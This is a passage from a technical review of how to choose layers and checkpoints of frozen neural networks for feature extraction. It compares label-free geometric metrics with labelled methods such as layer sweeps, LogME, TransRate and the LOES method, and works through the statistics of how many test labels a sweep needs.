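Even so, the masked models are a reason not to apply IdEst's rule outside vision. A higher ID went with better features in those models, so choosing the lowest ID would have tended to select a worse model. The results may differ from those in vision because these comparisons used the best layer and the vision studies used the last, or because the type of data was different.

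Only the pitch-transposition measure ranked models consistently. Its correlations across models were 1.00 for pitch, 0.75 for key and 0.80 for chords. It scores every layer against the same known transpositions, so its scores are comparable across models.

### Language models: an earlier peak

Cheng and colleagues compared the ID profiles of their five language models with the models' surprisal, a measure of text prediction that is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Across combinations of model and corpus, the depth at which the ID peak began correlated with surprisal at 0.65, so models whose peak began earlier tended to predict better. A higher peak also went with lower surprisal, but that correlation of −0.46 was not significant at the 5% level.

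They suggest that a model that finishes analyzing the text earlier has more layers left to refine its prediction. The study avoids some of the usual problems because all five models have 32 layers, vectors of width 4,096 and similar numbers of parameters.

However, the 15 points come from only five models on three corpora. The three points for each model are not independent, and OPT, whose peak begins about ten layers later than the others', could account for much of the correlation. The models also split text into tokens differently, which can change the average surprisal per token even if two models predict the text equally well. And predicting the next token well doesn't guarantee better frozen features for other tasks. The result justifies testing more models, but it can't yet be used to choose between them.

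### Checkpoints of one run can mislead too

Checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during one training run, should be the easiest models to compare because they share the same width, training objective, data and pooling rule. Mordacq and colleagues found that ID fell as accuracy rose in runs of VICReg, DINO and I-JEPA, although ID was less informative during roughly the first ten passes through the data. Effective rank was less reliable. In the I-JEPA runs of Thilak and colleagues, it rose early and then dropped quickly, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank.

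Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, found a case in which most of the metrics failed together. Kakati generated images from three known numbers, two for shape and one for energy, and trained small transformers to give similar vectors to two versions of each image, which differed only in random grain. At each checkpoint, Kakati used linear probes to recover the three numbers. Their average $R^2$, the share of variation they explained, measured how well the numbers could still be recovered from the network.

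In nine of ten runs with the standard settings, this share rose, then dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose. Kakati tracked 11 label-free signals and compared runs that declined with runs that didn't. After the drop, the declining runs looked better on eight of the signals, including ID and LiDAR.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss, the highest RankMe or the highest LiDAR gave an $R^2$ that was a median of 0.21 below the best checkpoint's, as did taking the last checkpoint. α-ReQ chose earlier checkpoints, which helped in the declining runs but reduced accuracy in the others, where the last checkpoint was nearly the best. The decline was also hard to detect as it happened. Even the best combination of signal and alarm method, picked in hindsight, gave a timely warning in only 9 of 26 declines.

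The networks typically lost one particular combination of shape and energy and kept the others readable. Measures of the features' overall geometry can miss this because losing one direction has little effect on a count of dozens of directions, and a more even spread over the remaining directions can raise the count.

It's unclear how common such declines are. The images were synthetic, the networks were small, and Kakati used a simplified version of the training method. The decline disappeared when the two versions of each image had only partly matching shapes, and it never appeared in a network trained to fill in hidden patches of the same images.

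### When a comparison is defensible

These metrics are safest for comparing hyperparameter settings of one training method, with the same architecture, width, layer, pooling rule and test images. RankMe suits methods that risk leaving directions unused, such as VICReg, but Thilak and colleagues found a poor correlation, which is a reason for caution. LiDAR is an option when the user knows how the training method alters its inputs. IdEst doesn't require that knowledge or the projector, and it did well on I-JEPA, where RankMe did poorly.

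Computing both ID and effective rank helps identify collapsed networks, which have low values of both. If the run with the lowest ID also has an unusually low effective rank, its low ID is probably a sign of collapse.

A sudden drop in effective rank between checkpoints is a useful warning that a network may be collapsing, but a steady rise doesn't show that later checkpoints are better. None of the networks in Kakati's runs collapsed, and the metrics couldn't measure what those networks had lost.

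These metrics can serve only as a rough first filter when comparing public models from different sources. The case for using them is strongest for intrinsic dimension at the last layer of vision models, on object recognition tasks. Even there, the score may be misleading for a model trained on both images and text, and the ranking should be used only if it beats one based on parameter count. For music and language models, the evidence doesn't yet support choosing a model by any general measure of shape.

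## If some labels are available, is a geometric metric still worth computing?

With a few hundred labelled examples or more, testing a probe on every layer is usually a better guide than a geometric metric, and it takes little more computation. With only tens of labels, the probes' scores are too noisy to distinguish between good layers, so a fixed depth or a combination of several layers is safer. Some researchers add a geometric penalty to a score computed from labels. In the most detailed test, this did far better than using the last layer, but four layers drawn at random did nearly as well.

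### Ways to use the labels

All the methods below can use the features from a single forward pass. For 10,000 texts, storing one pooled vector from each of Llama3 8B's 32 layers takes about 2.6 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

With some labels, the most direct way to choose a layer is a layer sweep, which trains a linear probe on each candidate layer and compares the results. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) points out that fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. A sweep may need few labeled examples. *SyncRA* (2026), which presents a method for training models on video and sound, compared 12 layers using 200 videos to fit the probes and 415 to test them. Layers can be ranked by validation accuracy or validation loss, and choosing by validation loss worked about as well as choosing by FEPoID for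 detecting wrong answers.

Labelled transferability scores use a formula in place of held-out examples. They can't simply use a probe's training accuracy, since a probe on wide vectors can fit a small training set at almost any layer. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, get around this by averaging over all possible probe weights instead of using the best ones. They model each label as $y_i = w^\top f_i$ plus noise, where $f_i$ is the feature vector, the weights $w$ are random with variance $1/\alpha$, and the noise has variance $1/\beta$. The evidence is the probability density of the observed labels under this model:

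$$p(y \mid F) = \int p(y \mid F, w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

LogME is the maximum log evidence over $\alpha$ and $\beta$, divided by the number of examples. For classification, You et al. compute it separately for each class, labeling examples 1 if they belong to the class and 0 otherwise, and average the results.

Working out the integral shows how LogME differs from a label-free metric. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix $FF^\top$, and let $c_i$ be the component of the label vector along the $i$-th eigenvector. Then

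$$\ln p(y \mid F) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left[\ln(2\pi s_i) + \frac{c_i^2}{s_i}\right], \qquad s_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Matrix-based entropy and RankMe depend only on the $\sigma_i$. LogME also depends on the $c_i$, so it is higher when the labels vary along the layer's directions with large $\sigma_i$.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation*, propose a score called TransRate, which subtracts the spread within classes from the total spread:

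$$\text{TransRate} = R(Z) - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}R(Z_c), \qquad R(Z) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\det\left(I + \frac{Z^\top Z}{n\epsilon}\right)$$

Here $Z_c$ holds the $n_c$ vectors of class $c$, $R(Z_c)$ uses $n_c$ in place of $n$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The formula subtracts the overall mean from the vectors but not each class's own mean, which is a problem with two classes. If the classes are equally large and equally spread out, their means lie at $m$ and $-m$, and $R$ has the same value for each class as for the whole set. TransRate is then 0 however far apart the classes are. This matters less with many classes, because together they cover more directions than any one class does.

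Huang and colleagues tested layer selection on two image networks adapted to CIFAR-100, with six candidate depths in the first and four in the second. TransRate found the best depth in both, but LogME's ranking correlated negatively with accuracy in the first. Huang and colleagues kept the layers up to the chosen depth, reinitialized the later ones and retrained the whole network, so the best depth in these tests may not give the best frozen features. Most other work on such scores compares whole models. For example, *Evidence > Intuition* (2022) applies LogME to language encoders, and *Occam's model* (2025) scores how easily a model's features separate the classes.

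Another option is to use all the layers. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) describes a learned weighted sum,

$$h(x) = \gamma\sum_\ell s_\ell\, h_\ell(x)$$

where the weights $s_\ell$ are positive and add up to 1. The probe then has only one extra number per layer to learn, plus an overall scale $\gamma$. A layer with very long vectors can dominate the sum unless the user rescales the layers first. In music models, this method did poorly when training data was scarce. More flexible combinations can do better. The one in *Vertical Fusion* (2026) reached an average of 91.4% on image classification, compared with 89.5% for the best single layer, though most of the rival combination methods barely beat that layer.

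### What each method costs

In timings by You and colleagues, most of the time went to extracting features, which LogME and a linear fit both require. Extraction took 1,130 of the 1,157 seconds needed to compute LogME on a text task, and 37 of 50 seconds on an image task. Fine-tuning with a search over settings took 100,200 and 161,000 seconds respectively, so LogME's speed-up of up to 3,200 times is relative to fine-tuning. Ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, needs much the same matrix calculation as LogME. It should therefore take about as long, and its accuracy on held-out examples is closer to what the user wants to know.

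| Method | Work after the forward pass | Labels needed to choose | Layers to run in later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free metric | one calculation per layer | none | up to the chosen layer |
| Layer sweep | one fit and test per layer | for fitting and testing | up to the chosen layer |
| LogME or TransRate | one calculation per layer | for scoring only | up to the chosen layer |
| Learned weighted sum | one joint training run | for training | all |

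The last column can matter most in a system that processes millions of inputs. Reading the features at half depth saves about half the computation on every input, while a weighted sum of all layers saves none.

### How many labels a layer sweep needs

Suppose a probe gets 80 of 100 test items right. The standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points. If a second layer with similar accuracy is tested on 100 different items, the standard error of the difference is about 5.7 points, which is larger than the gap between many reasonable layers.

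Testing both layers on the same items reduces this error. Both probes will get most of the easy items right and many of the hard ones wrong, and these items cancel out of the difference. If only the first layer is right on $b$ items and only the second on $c$ items, out of $n$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For example, with $b = 8$ and $c = 4$, the layers could have accuracies of 82% and 78%. The standard error of the 4-point difference is 3.4 points, compared with 5.6 for separate test sets. The first layer's lead is still only slightly more than one standard error.

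The next table gives the number of shared test items at which a difference equals two standard errors.

| Difference in accuracy | Layers disagree on 5% of items | Layers disagree on 12% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 120 | 300 |
| 2 points | 500 | 1,200 |
| 1 point | 2,000 | 4,800 |

These numbers apply to two layers chosen in advance. In a sweep over 32 layers, the highest score is partly luck, so that layer's accuracy needs to be measured again on new items. The numbers also don't include the variation from fitting each probe to a small training set.

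A sweep doesn't have to rank every layer correctly, though. If two layers differ by one point, picking the worse one loses only one point, and 100 items are usually enough to rule out a layer that is 15 points worse.

The sweep is worth doing only if it gains enough over a fixed rule. In the language models Odonnat and colleagues tested, the best location for each model beat the fixed one at 60% depth by about 0.4 points on average. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 12,000 test items, even if the layers disagreed on only 5% of them. The 0.4-point gain is an average over 24 tasks, so a sweep for a single task might gain more.

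Labels are more useful in vision. The best fixed location, just after the activation function in the last layer's feed-forward step, recovered 42% of the available gain. Choosing the best depth for the same kind of vector, separately for each model and dataset, raised this to 78%, which is an upper limit because the researchers chose the depth using test results.

### LOES: a labelled score with a geometric penalty

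Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, combine labels and geometry in a method called layer-wise optimal embedding selection (LOES). It selects several layers, usually three or four, as follows:

1. Take a labelled calibration set, by default 20% of the training data. Let $X_\ell$ hold its centred vectors at layer $\ell$, and let $Y$ hold the labels, with a 1 in the column of the right class and 0 elsewhere.
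2. Fit a ridge regression from each layer to the labels. With a penalty $\lambda$, its weights are $(X_\ell^\top X_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1}X_\ell^\top Y$.
3. Choose the layer with the lowest value of $\text{Loss} + \alpha(1 - \text{Iso})$. Loss is the mean squared error of the fit. Iso, the isotropy score, is the mean of the eigenvalues of the layer's covariance matrix divided by their standard deviation.
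4. From every remaining layer, remove what a linear map can predict from the layers already chosen. Fit what is left to the residual, which is the labels minus the current prediction.
5. Choose the layer with the lowest score:

$$\text{Score} = \text{Loss} + \alpha(1 - \text{Iso}) + \gamma\,\text{Red} - \eta\,\text{Tri}$$

6. Fit the new layer's original vectors to the original labels, add the result to the current prediction, and return to step 4 until there are enough layers.

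Red measures the new layer's overlap with the most similar layer already chosen. Tri is the average area of triangles whose corners are three class means. The default weights are $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$. Afterwards, a small trainable step reduces each chosen layer to 256 numbers, and a classifier uses them together.

From the third layer on, step 6 leaves a residual that no longer shows what the earlier layers missed. Each new fit predicts the full labels, so after two good layers the summed prediction is roughly twice the labels, and the residual is roughly the labels with a minus sign.

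The isotropy score is the participation ratio (PR) in another form. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\text{Iso} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{PR}}{D - \text{PR}}}$$

where $D$ is the width. With the default weights, this term may matter more than the labels. For vectors of width 768, raising the participation ratio from 20 to 60 lowers the score by 0.13. If Loss is averaged over classes as well as examples, as is usual, a perfect fit lowers the score by at most 0.08 with 11 equally common classes and by 0.005 with 196.

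### The argument for isotropy

Batra and colleagues support the isotropy term with a theorem about ridge regression. They assume that the label is a linear function of the features plus noise, and that the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction. The ridge penalty shrinks the estimated weights, most strongly along directions with little variance. They prove that, for a fixed total variance, the error from this shrinkage is smallest when every direction has the same variance.

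The proof is correct, but it leaves out the error caused by noise. It also concerns error in the weights, while users care about error in the predictions. A wrong weight on a direction that hardly varies has little effect on predictions. The table compares two layers with two directions each and the same total variance. The penalty, the noise variance and the variance of each true weight are all 1.

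| | Variances 1 and 1 | Variances 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage error in the weights | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Noise error in the weights | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Total error in the predictions | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The isotropic layer has the lower shrinkage error, as the theorem requires, but its predictions are worse because it leaves two directions to learn from the same data instead of one.

The assumption that the weights are isotropic is also harder to justify when labels are available. It makes sense when nothing is known about the task, but labels show which directions matter. Batra and colleagues acknowledge that isotropy may not be the best choice for a task that favours particular directions.

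### What LOES gains, and what isotropy contributes

On images, Batra and colleagues compared LOES with the last layer for six frozen models and seven datasets, using five random seeds. LOES was significantly better in 37 of the 42 combinations. With the small DINOv2, it raised accuracy from 48.6 to 60.9% on car models but only from 93.7 to 94.3% on Mini-ImageNet. LOES was significantly worse in two combinations, by at most 0.25 points. Both paired DeiT, which was trained on ImageNet labels, with datasets drawn from ImageNet, so the last layer should already be close to the best.

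The gains were larger in speech. For wav2vec 2.0, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 69.1% at recognising emotions and from 90.9% to 98.7% at detecting fake speech. The gains for labelling every pixel of an image ranged from 0.01 to 3.14 points.

LOES also beat most simple ways of combining layers. Over the seven image datasets, the small DINOv2 averaged 73.5% with its last layer, 75.0% with a learned weighted sum of layers, 75.4% with the last three layers joined and 78.0% with three layers chosen by LOES. But the learned weighted sum beat LOES by about one point at detecting fake news from text and images.

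The most informative comparison used ModernBERT, a 22-layer language model, to sort user requests into categories. The table gives the accuracy (%) on two datasets.

| Layers used | MASSIVE Scenario | MTOP |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 62.84 | 78.07 |
| Last four | 63.35 | 79.23 |
| Four by curvature | 61.43 | 76.68 |
| Four by intrinsic dimension | 73.71 | 90.36 |
| Four by entropy | 74.55 | 91.91 |
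| Four at random | 77.47 | 93.88 |
| Four by LOES | 78.51 | 94.48 |
| Four with the most accurate probes | 78.81 | 94.55 |

The four random layers recovered over 90% of LOES's gain and beat all three label-free metrics, probably because random layers are spread over the network, while a metric that changes smoothly with depth tends to pick neighbouring layers with much the same information. Random choice isn't reliable, since three random layers reached only 66.78% on the first dataset. Evenly spaced layers would avoid an unlucky selection without needing labels, but Batra and colleagues did not test them.

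The sweep in the last row took 840 seconds, compared with 5 for LOES, mostly because it trained each probe for five passes through the data. Ranking the layers by a closed-form ridge fit, which LOES computes anyway, would be about as fast as LOES.

Batra and colleagues tried all 220 sets of three layers in BERT-base, which shows roughly how far LOES falls short of the best choice. On MTOP, the best set scored 97.83%, LOES 96.67% and the last layer 95.51%. On a dataset of emotions in tweets, the best set scored 71.08%, LOES 69.39% and the last layer 68.40%. LOES chose the last three layers on that dataset.

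Removing the isotropy term hurt ModernBERT much more than wav2vec 2.0. For ModernBERT on MTOP, with 64 calibration examples, four layers chosen by the ridge loss alone gave 90.6%, and adding isotropy raised this to 95.9%. For wav2vec 2.0 on fake speech, the overlap penalty alone gave 97.9%, and the full score, which includes isotropy, gave 98.3%. Isotropy was not tested alone, so these results don't show how much the labels contribute. They may contribute little in ModernBERT, where 64 calibration examples did as well as 512.

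Part of the benefit may also come from how Batra and colleagues trained the final classifiers. They used 15 passes at a single learning rate, which may have been too few. That could explain why, on the same sentences, BERT-large's last layer gave 82% accuracy for 18 broad categories of request but only 15% for 60 finer ones. Gradient descent learns slowly along directions in which the features vary little, so isotropic layers have an advantage when training stops early. A fully fitted logistic regression on standardised features might show a smaller benefit.

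### Choosing by the number of labels

Without labels, the fixed locations from Odonnat and colleagues are the obvious starting point. A measure of spread can still help detect a layer that has collapsed or one where a few massive activations dominate.

Tens of labels are better used to train the final probe than to choose a layer, because accuracy measured on so few examples is imprecise. With 20 test items and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 9 points. Combining a few layers avoids having to choose one. *LAMP* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate predictor to each of three layers of an image model and to its final output, then adds up their class scores. With up to 16 labelled images per class, this beat using the final output alone by an average of 1.1 points in a vision transformer and 1.6 in a ResNet-50, although it used additional labelled images to set the mixture.

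Evidence from a related problem, choosing among checkpoints of one training run, also favours combining. In *$\epsilon$-Seg++* (2026), a paper on labelling microscope images, the single best checkpoint and an average of the best five performed similarly on typical validation sets. On the worst of 50 random validation sets, the average was better in 72 of 84 settings.

With thousands of labels, a layer sweep is a better way to choose a layer than a geometric metric, because it measures accuracy on the task itself and can find a layer that suits that task. A geometric metric could at most break ties between layers whose accuracies the sweep can't separate, and choosing the wrong one of those would lower accuracy only slightly.

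Geometric metrics are easier to justify when one stored set of features has to serve many future tasks. Nobody can test on tasks that don't exist yet, so it is reasonable to assume that any direction might matter. Storage also limits how many layers can be kept. For 100 million texts, one layer of Llama3 8B takes about 0.8 terabytes at 16-bit precision, and all 32 take 26. Storing three or four layers from different depths would take about a tenth of that space and leave some choice for later. Testing on a few labelled tasks that resemble the expected ones is still the best way to decide which layers to keep.
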